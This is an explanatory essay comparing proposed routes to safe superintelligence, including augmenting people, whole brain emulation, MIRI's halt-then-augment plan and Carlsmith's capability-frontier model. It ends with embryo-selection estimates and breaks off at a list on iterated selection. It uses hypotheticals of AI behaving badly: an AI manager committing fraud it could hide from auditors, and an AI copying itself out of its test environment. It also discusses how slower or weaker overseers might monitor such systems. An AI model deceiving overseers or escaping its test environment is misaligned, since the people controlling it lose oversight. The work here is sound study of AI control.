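# Augmenting or uploading people before building superintelligence: proposed development sequences and whether they could work

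## What sequences have been proposed, and how do they differ from building AGI directly?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want people to become smarter, or to run as software, before anyone builds machines that can outthink everybody. AI companies instead build general-purpose AI directly and try to make it safe as they go. The idea of starting with people dates back to at least 2009. Its supporters have discussed it mostly in talks, blog posts and strategy documents, along with a couple of widely read books, and have never settled on one version.

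### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. For example, a single program would qualify if it could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and fix its software about as well as the employees who do those jobs now. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) similarly defines human-level machine intelligence as a machine that matches the typical human in most professions. Superintelligence is an AI system, or some other mind, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It would be better at virology than any living virologist and better at negotiation than any living diplomat.

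Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue aims that its makers and the people it affects can accept, even when it is powerful. For example, an AI manager told to raise a company's profits is aligned with respect to fraud only if it would avoid fraud even when it could fool every auditor, not just when it would be caught.

In a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), briefly explained why alignment looks hard. She argued that the smarter an agent is, the more deeply it can change the world to suit its goals. She said most changes that deep would kill everyone, and that the values a machine might have vary far more than those of animals. She also expected events to move fast, because an AGI could copy itself, run on faster hardware, cooperate smoothly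 with its copies and redesign itself.

Augmentation means making biological people more intelligent by genetic, surgical or other means. Selecting embryos by a genetic score for cognitive ability would be a mild form of it.

In whole brain emulation, technicians would scan a particular brain and run a model of it on a computer, so that the model thinks and acts as that brain would. In Bostrom's description, they freeze the brain or vitrify it (turn it into a glassy solid without ice crystals), cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with microscopes. Software then extracts the connectome, the map of the neurons and their connections, and a supercomputer runs it together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. The resulting person-like program is called an upload. If a program made from a retired judge's brain remembered her cases, argued as she did and wanted what she had wanted,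 it would be her upload.

An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original person's abilities, memories and values. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an emulation as "enhanced human labor" only if it keeps human motivations. If a copy is too crude to keep them, he classes it as AI. Bostrom expected crude copies to come first, with distorted minds that are only roughly human. He also expected that, even before then, emulation research would spill over into brain-like AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying any person.

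The appeal of both augmented people and uploads is that they start from human motives. But an upload is software, so it can run fast and in many copies, while a person with an augmented brain can do neither.

### Four routes

The four routes share a destination, a superintelligence that people can live with, and differ in what comes before it. The first is the default path:

1. Companies build AGI with the researchers and methods they have.
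2. Those researchers test it and try to align it, with AI systems as assistants.
3. AI systems take over more and more of the work of aligning and testing their successors.
4. One of the successors is superintelligent.

Some developers have planned step 3. Carlsmith's example is OpenAI's former "superalignment" team, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

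Route 2 begins with a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, describe it most fully in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

1. Governments shut down frontier AI development and enforce the ban.
2. Biotechnologists augment a group of people, slowly, to a step or two beyond researchers such as Einstein or John von Neumann.
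3. A large number of these people work on alignment for years or decades.
4. They build a superintelligence whose design they understand, where today's developers grow systems that nobody can fully read.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the other steps are useless without the first, because augmented researchers could not beat the AI industry in a race. Augmentation is meant to make the alignment problem solvable at all, given a great deal of time. The plan still allows some uses of AI, since they think systems aimed narrowly at biotechnology might speed up step 2.

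Route 3 relies on uploads and includes no halt. It is the main subject of Salamon's talk:

1. Neuroscientists and engineers produce working uploads before anyone builds AGI.
2. People run the uploads in many copies and, as hardware allows, much faster than a biological brain.
3. The uploads work out safety measures and design an AGI.
4. They monitor that AGI and each later generation, up to superintelligence.

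Salamon thought that uploads would eventually build AGI unless research stopped for good, because if human researchers can design an AGI, simulated ones can design it faster. The move from a world with uploads to one with superintelligent AI is the second transition, and it carries its own risk.

Route 4 turns the beginning of route 3 around, so that an AGI comes before the uploads:

1. Developers build a limited AGI, one with restricted abilities or a restricted task.
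2. They satisfy themselves that it is safe enough for one job, and use it to develop the technology for uploads.
3. The uploads examine the limited AGI that helped to make them.
4. They design a stronger AGI, check it, and start on the next one only if it passes.
5. The last in the line is superintelligent.

Salamon gave the basic sequence in one line: "Partial AGI makes Whole Brain Emulation, makes more sophisticated AGI." Carlsmith describes a version of the first half, in which a narrow "scientist AI" helps people reach whole brain emulation. Neither spells out the repeated safety check in steps 3 and 4, which each AGI must pass before anyone uses it or builds a stronger one. The closest idea is a separate suggestion in a conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011), that fast uploads in many copies could more easily monitor later, less humanlike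 generations of AGI. The full version of Route 4 combines the basic sequence with this monitoring.

| Route | What must exist at each step | What must not yet exist | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Default path | (1) AGI; (2) methods for aligning it; (3) AI systems that can align their successors; (4) superintelligence | Nothing is off limits in principle; developers hold back what they judge unsafe | Today's researchers, then increasingly AI systems |
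| 2. Halt, then augment | (1) an enforceable worldwide ban; (2) augmented people; (3) a solution to alignment; (4) superintelligence | AGI or anything stronger, until step 3 is complete | Governments police the ban; augmented researchers judge the AI designs |
| 3. Uploads first | (1) uploads; (2) hardware to run many of them fast; (3) an AGI of the uploads' design; (4) later generations, up to superintelligence | Any AGI, including brain-like AI, until the uploads work | Uploads |
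| 4. Limited AGI, then uploads | (1) a limited AGI; (2) good evidence that it is safe for its one job; (3) uploads; (4) stronger AGIs, one at a time; (5) superintelligence | Any AGI beyond the limited one, until the uploads work; after that, any AGI whose predecessor has not passed its check | Today's researchers check the limited AGI; uploads check it again, and then every later one |

Only routes 1 and 4 require today's researchers to check an AGI. Someone who wants better checkers because people today cannot tell a safe AGI from a dangerous one therefore needs to explain why the limited AGI in route 4 would be easier to check. Routes 2 and 3 avoid this problem, but someone could build an AGI while the augmenting or uploading is still under way. Route 2 includes a ban to prevent this, whereas route 3 depends entirely on finishing the uploads first.

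A simple model from Carlsmith helps compare the routes. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as the frontier stays inside the range. On the default path both advance at once, and the hope is that the range advances quickly enough. Route 2 freezes the frontier while augmented people extend the range. Route 4 is supposed to advance the frontier one AGI at a time, with the uploads confirming before each AGI is built that it falls within the range.

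### How the idea developed

In an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of intelligence, the vast majority said that whole brain emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. Salamon reported this in the opening line of her abstract, without giving the number of respondents or the wording of the question. Khan's write-up of the summit for *Discover* magazine lists her talk on AGI and one by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg on a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation. The workshop participants were not a neutral sample, but the poll does establish that the preference was already popular among the few people then thinking about the matter.

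The website of AGI-11, a research conference, posted the abstract on 3 June 2011. The recording of Salamon's talk, which was joint work with her colleague Carl Shulman, came out only in January 2014, but *Two MIRI talks from AGI-11* (MIRI, 2014) lists the talk as one given at the 2011 conference. It is very probably the talk that the abstract announced under a slightly different title. Route 4 therefore dates back to at least 2011. Salamon mentioned it only in passing, as "another possibility", and left the details to the pair's companion talk on giving AGIs risk-averse preferences. She was mildly positive about route 3. She thought the chances were "probably better" with uploads than without, was least certain that anyone could make uploads come first, and recommended only looking into it.

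Bostrom took up the same question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) and did not reach a firm answer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's March 2015 summary of the passage for an online reading group, he thought uploads would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, into machine intelligence, but the total risk was unclear once a second transition was included. Promoting emulation then looked better to someone who doubted that humans would solve the problem of controlling AI, and worse to someone who feared brain-like AI or a world with many competing powers.

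His own favourite, in the article of September 2014, was augmentation. The relevant heading is "Competent humans first, please", and what follows is quite unlike route 2. He proposed no halt. He even conceded that smarter people would do better computer science and so bring forward the day when machines overtake us, and he still thought it better on balance to have more competent people in charge when that day came. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard an earlier arrival as fatal to the whole idea. (Bostrom has since moved, it seems, away from caution: Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* contrasts a later paper of his, which a prominent advocate of faster AI progress praised, with the more precautionary stance of the 2014 book.)

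Two documents from 2017 are relevant to the sequence, though neither quite proposes it. Eth (2017) compared the safety of three ways to reach human-level AI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a particular brain. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. In forward order, its plan begins with a "minimal aligned AGI", a system with only the abilities its purpose requires. A careful project uses this system to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks, which yield a technology that ends the period of acute danger. In the stable period that follows, decision-makers can improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem without time pressure.

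That resembles route 4, except that MIRI did not say which technology would fill the role that uploads have there. A reader commenting on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* guessed that the candidates included whole brain emulation and intelligence enhancement, which is plausible. MIRI did say in the appeal that it expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger. On that forecast, uploads and augmented people would not arrive in time.

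Six years later MIRI had given up on this plan and placed its hopes in governments instead of an early, limited AGI. In its strategy update that January, MIRI (2024) made its main policy aim an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed" and nobody malicious or careless could get hold of such systems. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that December that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

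Augmentation appears in the January update only in the footnotes, as the view of particular people. According to one note, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, but should pursue cognitive enhancement, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Route 2 can therefore include uploads as well, and the halt is what distinguishes it. People at MIRI differ in how hopeful they are about alignment research, according to the same note. A second note gives a more practical reason for the idea, which Soares had proposed as an alternative to AGI research. Regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI, whereas with emulation or enhancement the risks are far lower and success is much easier to recognise.

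Readers of the update's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether the halt has to come first. One asked why people worried about AI should not put their next unit of effort into uploading. He pointed out that a pause might be short or fragile, and that making use of it would require a field of researchers who were already trained. Another replied that uploading and serious enhancement looked many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years. The first commenter also ranked a moratorium above uploads, and uploads above superintelligence from machine learning, but he wanted some work on uploads to go on alongside the campaign for a moratorium. The disagreement was mostly about timing, and resolving it depends on how long a halt would last.

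Carlsmith treats augmentation and uploading as possible "waystations", his word for intermediate goals from which the rest of the way should be easier. He reads MIRI's leadership as favouring a global pause followed by enhanced human labour, and notes that the pause may well be necessary if enhancement takes a long time. But he lists many other waystations, including automated alignment researchers, AI that helps make a pause enforceable, and new ways to formally verify a system's safety, and he sees no need to settle on one. His next essays argue for using AI labour to improve safety, which puts him closer to the default path than to any of the alternatives.

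Yudkowsky and Soares are the firmest of these writers about the order, but they are tentative about augmentation itself. They call it the most promising option they know of for the time after a shutdown and want much more investment in it, but they say it is "very uncertain" whether such a plan would work out and urge humanity to look into several paths that do not involve AI. Some philanthropic money has gone to augmentation. *SFF's HSEE grant round* describes a themed round of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". Yudkowsky and Soares are firm about the halt. They write that a reader who dislikes augmenting anyone can still join them in shutting down frontier AI development, and that the argument about whether to ban or subsidise human enhancement can wait until afterwards.

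## Why might smarter or faster people make AGI safer?

Routes 2, 3 and 4 all depend on the claim that augmented people or uploads would handle AGI better than today's researchers do. The argument for uploads is mostly that they would be faster, and the argument for augmented people is mostly that they would have better judgement. Both would also be a closer match for the AGI they have to check, and would add to the labour that goes into safety.

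### More time to think

If one group in a race to build AGI is a few years ahead, it can use that time to work on safety, but a few years may be too short. Salamon used the atomic bomb as her model and put the American lead over the next country at four years. In that time, uploads running 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain could do 4,000 years of thinking, and uploads running 100 times as fast could do 400. She added that this would require enough hardware to run them so fast. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom similarly thought emulation would lengthen the lead of whichever group developed it first, and might let that group go on to build AI with little disturbance from rivals.

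The 4,000 years are all thinking time. To learn how a new AI system behaves, an upload still has to train and run it, and the computers take as long as they did before. Suppose a project takes today's researchers ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting on machines. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to a little over three days, but the year of waiting remains. The whole project goes slightly less than ten times faster, and no further gain in thinking speed can push it past ten.

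Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If researchers now spend a share *w* of their time waiting on machines, thinking *s* times faster speeds up their work by a factor of 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*). With *w* = 0.1 and *s* = 1,000, that factor is 1 / 0.1009, or about 9.9. Salamon's four-year lead then allows about 40 years of research at today's pace.

| Share of the work that waits on machines | Worth of a four-year lead if thought runs 100 times faster | Worth of a four-year lead if thought runs 1,000 times faster |
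|---|---|---|
| None | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 0.1% | 364 years | about 2,000 years |
| 1% | 201 years | 364 years |
| 10% | 37 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 8 years |

The tenth is only an assumption to show the arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on it. Forty years is still a full research career, so the argument holds at that share, though it is much weaker. If half the work has to wait on machines, uploads only double the lead.

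However, the share could change. In her 2011 abstract, Salamon named three ways uploads could make later AGI safer. One is that fast uploads would have far more researcher thinking available for each unit of computing power than anyone has today. That would favour deep theoretical understanding over "brute force" methods that need a lot of hardware, so researchers would choose work that needs fewer machine runs.

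Alignment research may benefit especially from faster thinking. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA, his term for augmentation), lists every reason he could think of that it might raise existential risk from AGI. Many are not his considered view, but two support the case for fast uploads. The first is that the important alignment problems mostly appear only in actual AGIs, so experiments on weaker systems teach researchers little, while capabilities researchers have plenty of useful experiments to run. If so, faster thinking would speed up alignment more than AGI design. The second is that alignment research is more serial. Researchers have to understand the known constraints before they know where to look, and extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. A fast upload could work through a long chain of dependent steps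 that many slower researchers could not divide among themselves.

On the other hand, theory that is never tested by experiment can go wrong for a very long time. Yudkowsky denies that anyone can solve alignment on paper, though people often take him for a believer in pure theory. If uploads have to build things to discover their mistakes, they will again have to wait for results. The argument also assumes that the leading group spends its time on safety rather than on designing an AGI sooner.

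### Better judgement

Even four thousand years of work would help little if researchers mistook a wrong answer for a right one. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers would make that mistake. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that humans are not at the level where believing they have solved alignment "strongly correlates with them actually having a solution". They compare this to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, which takes nuclear physics, should feel different from merely being convinced that one knows, but the alchemists could not tell the two apart. Later scientists have also held on to pet theories until the evidence forced them to give them up, and some never did. In most fields this does little harm, because researchers can find the error in the next experiment. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an error about superintelligence to kill everyone,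 leaving nobody to try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He worked out general relativity from slight clues, long before clocks on satellites could show its effects plainly. They suggest that people a step or two beyond him or von Neumann might begin to notice when they were rationalising, or looking only for confirmation, and correct for it. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar territory. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think AI can supply this judgement instead, because researchers who cannot recognise a correct solution have no correct answers to train an AI on and cannot check the one it proposes.

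In an online exchange, Yudkowsky condensed the position to "back off and augment". The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked how augmented people would then solve the problem. He answered that they could do it however they liked once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't, and that any group that still needed his hints should augment further. One critic objected that this was OpenAI's plan with people in place of AI systems, and that it was worse because AI systems are easier to control. Another participant replied that augmentation starts with beings whose aims are roughly acceptable and has to make them more intelligent, which is a problem in biology, whereas the AI companies start with intelligence and have to get the aims right. This reply depends on augmented people keeping their values.

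It also leaves Yudkowsky's answer without a way to tell whether augmentation has gone far enough. A group with false confidence in its alignment work could just as easily be wrong in believing it had outgrown overconfidence. It would need some outside test of its judgement, and the psychology of overconfidence is the obvious place to look for one.

*Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence: overestimation, which is thinking too highly of one's own performance or chances; overplacement, which is exaggerating how much better one is than others; and overprecision, which is being too certain of one's judgements. The alchemists' failing was mostly overprecision, but much of the research comparing stronger and weaker performers measures overestimation.

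The most encouraging result comes from *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* (2023), which compared about 110 students' predicted and actual marks on four tests. The top-scoring quarter was significantly less overconfident than the bottom two quarters. Part of that difference comes from measuring overconfidence as the predicted mark minus the actual one. If every student had predicted the same mark, the weakest would still have come out as the most overconfident. Exam marks are also only a rough measure of intelligence.

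Other findings suggest that knowing how far to trust oneself is largely a separate ability. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (2021), participants said how confident they were while learning a task from feedback. The match between their confidence and accuracy did not correlate significantly with their overall performance, although participants with a closer match improved faster. *Metacognition and self-concept* (2021) reviews earlier work in which some people were consistently more overconfident than others, whatever their performance. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (2022) reports that people in one study overestimated their intelligence by as much as 30 IQ points.

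*The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014) notes that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment instead of choosing tricky ones. This is encouraging for everyday judgement but worrying for alignment, where the questions are very unfamiliar.

This evidence is inconclusive because Yudkowsky and Soares predict a change above the present human range, where nobody can yet test anyone. A weak trend among ordinary students could coexist with a sharp change higher up. But the evidence psychologists can collect within the present range gives the prediction little support.

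A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's list estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and argued that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI, even now that everyone has heard of AI. He concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Others in the thread disputed the number because it assumes a worldwide average IQ of 100, and revised estimates ranged from one million to about seven and a half million. The argument doesn't depend on the exact number, but it does assume that AI is very dangerous, since clever people who ignore a small risk are making no mistake. The observation should therefore trouble anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. One person who replied guessed that augmentation would still be very valuable, but that if the commenter was right, influencing other traits too, for example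 through good parenting, would matter more.

Another of the three mechanisms in Salamon's abstract could improve judgement without raising anyone's intelligence. She says psychologists already know a good deal about people, so planners could choose in advance whose brains to emulate and design institutions with the right incentives for the uploads. In her talk, she added that operators could test an upload, restart it from the same saved state and test it again, though she thought moral objections might rule this out. Such tests would directly measure how often a particular upload is wrong when it feels sure. Nobody can measure this as cleanly in a biological person, who remembers the last test. Careful selection and well-designed institutions could also reduce overconfidence among today's researchers. Anyone who regards overconfidence as the main obstacle should probably try that first,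 since it costs far less than augmentation or uploading.

### Would more intelligence lower the risk at all?

Benson-Tilsen's own case for augmentation is more general and does not need a threshold beyond Einstein. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, which he posted as tsvibt, he applies the reversal test, a method that Bostrom helped to devise for arguments about enhancement. It has three steps:

1. Would making many people less intelligent reduce existential risk? He thinks not.
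2. How plausible is it that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best one? Not very.
3. So an increase would probably reduce the risk.

Benson-Tilsen admits that this is not a proof. The first step may be the weak point. Someone who thinks a shortage of brilliant researchers is holding AGI back could reasonably answer that a duller humanity would be safer, or at least safe for longer. Benson-Tilsen himself challenges the second step in the companion piece. The present level of intelligence could be special because laws, norms and regulators have had time to adapt to it. A sudden jump might leave regulators unable to keep up with the people they regulate.

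He argues that intelligence would help safety more than it would add to the danger, because causing a good effect is different from causing a large one. People who want to build any powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each failure, but those who want a safe one may get a single attempt, where they have to rely on understanding instead of trial and error. Extra intelligence therefore helps the careful project more. He also expects much smarter AI researchers to see the danger sooner, and thinks an ordinary researcher would find it harder to carry on if most of the people who were obviously smarter said the work was deadly.

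The companion piece counters nearly all of this. It argues that research on making AI more capable offers more openings for new ideas, which quickly lead to others, and pays better. Alignment needs patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own reasoning, which depend less on IQ. Persuading policymakers takes legwork and time more than brilliance. The piece compares the result to a three-year-old who wakes up with an adult's strength, which would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Part 1 replies that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, so better brains should improve them too. That is plausible, but the psychological findings above suggest that they would improve by less.

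Many of these worries depend on how augmentation happens. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone can get it, since he thinks restricting access would be impractical and ethically fraught. He also suggests that alignment gains most from a few extremely able people, while research on stronger AI also gains from a larger number of moderately able ones. If so, giving many people a modest boost would be the worst version for safety. The halt in Route 2 removes much of the danger that augmented people will speed up AGI, but perhaps not all of it. Governments can find large data centres, but theoretical work needs only ordinary computers and conversation, and he expects augmentation to speed up that work most. In *New cause area* (2026), he was still unsure about the overall effect but thought augmentation "likely quite helpful".

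### A smaller gap between checker and checked

*Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's argument that uploads could help people control AI, because control is probably easier when the cognitive differences between an AI and its controllers are smaller. A teacher can mark the work of a pupil who is slightly ahead of her, but may not understand the work of one who is years ahead. Bostrom also expected a smaller intelligence explosion if AI arrived in a world that already had uploads, because they would be comparatively numerous and fast.

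A faster supervisor has more time to respond to an AI. Salamon pointed out that computers seem slow to a fast upload. If an AI takes ten minutes to copy itself out of its test environment, a human supervisor may not have finished reading the first alert, but an upload running 1,000 times faster experiences those ten minutes as about a week. Salamon also mentioned Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Uploads would speed up along with the computers, so from their point of view the decline would stop, and they could keep better track of their experimental AI programs. The remaining mechanism in her abstract, monitoring later AGIs, also relies on computers seeming slow to uploads.

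This is the same slowness that reduced 4,000 years to 40. Machines that seem slow to an upload hold up its research, because it has to wait for experimental results, but they are easier for it to monitor. The bottleneck therefore weakens the case for uploads as researchers but not as monitors.

But watching an AI in slow motion only helps a supervisor who can understand what it is doing. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess will not work out why a grandmaster moved a pawn, even with a week to study the board. Bostrom described emulations as faster and more numerous than people but not much better in quality of thought. The AI can also run on faster hardware, and if its software is more efficient than a simulated brain, it could be faster than the uploads too. Augmented people would have a better chance of understanding what an AI is doing, but no extra speed to follow it in real time.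 Uploads of augmented people would have both advantages but would require both technologies.

The gap would also reopen, because even a researcher augmented well beyond any living genius would be far behind a mature superintelligence. Critics object that nobody can control something so much more capable. Supporters answer that the augmented researchers should instead design a system whose aims are good enough that it needs no control, and that they can do this while the system is still within their reach. That plan depends mostly on the researchers' judgement, because they would have to know the design was right before the system outgrew them. Route 4 avoids a single large leap, but its success depends on how well its repeated checks work.

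### Where extra human labour would count

The model that Carlsmith uses, with its capability frontier and safety range, shows what all this extra ability is for. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* he names three "security factors" that help a developer to keep the first inside the second:

- **Safety progress** extends the range. Examples are better control over an AI's motives and tighter limits on what it is able to do.
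- **Risk evaluation** finds out where the range ends and where the frontier is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and forecasts of what the next system will be able to do.
- **Capability restraint** holds the frontier back, through a developer's own caution, limits on computing power, or rules that governments enforce.

He pictures an expedition through a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. A heat lamp clears the slime (safety progress), a torch shows where it is (risk evaluation), and the explorers must be willing to stop until the way is clear (capability restraint). Augmented people and uploads can work on any of these. Extra thinking time would mainly go into safety progress. Better judgement would improve risk evaluation, as would a smaller gap between the AI and the people checking it. Capability restraint would gain least, unless smarter people are better at persuading others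 to wait.

A made-up example shows why it matters where augmented researchers' labour goes. A developer's frontier is at 6 and its safety range ends at 7. If the frontier advances by 1 a year and the range by 0.5, the frontier reaches the end of the range in two years. If augmented researchers add 0.5 a year to the range, the frontier stays one point inside it indefinitely. If they also add 0.5 a year to the frontier, it again reaches the end of the range in two years, and if they instead double both original rates, it does so in one. A general increase in human ability is therefore not enough and could do harm. The increase has to favour safety, and the two halves of Benson-Tilsen's argument conflict on whether it would.

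Carlsmith calls this a toy model. It simplifies AI capability, which has many dimensions, though he thinks the model extends to them. A bigger problem is that "can build safely" has at least two meanings. A company might be able to handle a system if it fully followed the best available advice, but not with its actual deadlines and managers. Augmented researchers can improve the advice but cannot make a company follow it. Each developer also has its own frontier and range. One firm's uploads extend only that firm's range unless it shares what they learn, and a reckless rival can cause a disaster on its own.

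AI systems can supply labour for the same purposes, and in *AI for AI safety* Carlsmith argues that using them to do so is crucial. (He states in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he writes only for himself, that he works at Anthropic.) Anyone who prefers human labour has to say what it would add. Someone who doubts that even a trustworthy AI researcher of human ability could solve alignment has to explain why an augmented person would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is that augmented people would have better judgement, but there is little evidence for this. The remaining reason to prefer people is the hope that augmented people and uploads would already have human motives, whereas developers have to instil good motives in an AI.

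AI labour has one clear practical advantage because it improves automatically as the frontier advances. Augmented people and uploads can't help until biology and neuroscience can produce them, and until then only restraint can keep the frontier within the safety range. In the example with made-up numbers, researchers who arrive in the third year join a developer that left its safety range a year earlier.

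## How far and how soon can human intelligence be raised?

Embryo selection is the only form of augmentation on sale in 2026, and it might add a few IQ points to the resulting child. Other methods might add far more, but nobody has made any of them work in people, and most also start with an embryo. The child then needs around two decades or more to become a researcher.

Supporters differ on how much enhancement is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a step or two beyond Einstein. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) wants many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of 205 (with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15), which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

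### Embryo selection

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually fertilises several eggs. For embryo selection, a laboratory also takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score. This is a sum over thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it goes with IQ in a large sample of adults. The parents then implant the highest-scoring embryo first. Their expected gain over a random choice is

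gain = *e*(*n*) × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the predictions for one couple's embryos. The other factor, *e*(*n*), is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) set *s*, the spread in predicted IQ among embryos, at 7.5 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. A blog post about the paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), calls 7.5 conservative because siblings' IQs typically have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. But 7.5 is the spread a perfect genetic score would show if additive genetic differences accounted for half the variance in IQ, and no real score comes close to that.

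For a real score, the spread is

*s* = 15 × *δ* × √½

Here *δ* is how many standard deviations ability rises between siblings for each standard deviation of the score. The factor √½ appears because genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the whole population.

The most accurate score described in a journal so far is probably one from 2026, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). Its developers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and on 736 pairs of American children, and estimated *δ* at about 0.45. That makes *s* about 4.8 points and the gain from ten embryos a little over 7 points. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the sibling with the higher score also has the higher IQ roughly 65% of the time.

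| Embryos to choose from | Published score that explains 5% of variance | 2026 score | Near-perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

The left-hand column uses the 5% figure that *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* gives for the main published intelligence score. That figure is slightly too high here, because part of it reflects differences between families that don't exist between siblings. In every column, each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

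*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a detailed critique, estimates a gain of about 3.5 points from ten embryos with the scores available in 2022. It also sets a ceiling of 6 points for any score built from the usual kind of genetic study, however large the study. The 2026 score's gain of 7.3 points is above this ceiling mostly because its developers corrected for measurement error. UK Biobank's reasoning test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck and lapses of attention affect the results. The correction raised *δ* from 0.355 to 0.456 in the British sample. Without it, the gain from ten embryos is 5.8 points, just under the ceiling. The correction is reasonable, since parents and safety planners care about ability and not about one noisy test. It would also raise the ceiling to nearly 8 points if the studies behind the ceiling used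 equally noisy tests. With or without the correction, the 2026 score would leave little room for improvement unless researchers can add rare variants, which such studies mostly miss.

The accuracy figure also cannot be independently verified. In the British sample, the new score explained 16.4% of the variance in test results among unrelated people, whereas *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* reports that earlier scores explained at most 11%. The developers sell a product built on the score and would not publish the full algorithm. One of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for that reason, and the editor who accepted it acknowledged the verification problem. A second score, built from public data, did confirm the paper's separate finding that most of the predictive power remains when siblings are compared.

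### Why the real gain is smaller

Few couples have ten embryos. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis first written in 2016, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen puts the median at around five, and many of those never become a child. With five embryos and the 2026 score, choosing the best one would add 5.6 points over a random pick. If it fails to implant, the second-best would add only 2.4, and the third-best nothing. Branwen modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients. With the best score of the time, selecting from ten embryos would add about 3 points without losses, but the expected gain was only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. The same proportional losses would cut the 7.3 points to between 1 and 1.7.

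The developers built their score from people of European descent, and it kept only 66% of its effect in African Americans, which would reduce the ideal gain from ten embryos to just under 5 points. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Some also consider the risk of disease.

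All these figures are predictions based on ordinary siblings whose parents did not select embryos. Branwen dates the first birth after embryo selection on several traits to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is about six. No one has yet compared the intelligence of adults born with and without selection.

A gain of 7 points would still matter if many people had it, because raising a large group's average by that much would give it roughly three to four times as many people with an IQ above 145. But Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects on society over 50 years. The best case is about a fifteenth of Benson-Tilsen's target of 105 extra points.

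American law largely leaves the choice of embryos to parents and clinics, while British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score. The American company Orchid screens embryos for the risk of schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and several other conditions. Two others, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began offering IQ predictions in 2025.

### Repeating the selection in a dish

If one round of selection adds little, a laboratory could run many rounds before anyone is born. In 2009 Shulman gave this idea its present form, iterated embryo selection. Shulman and Bostrom describe the cycle in four steps:

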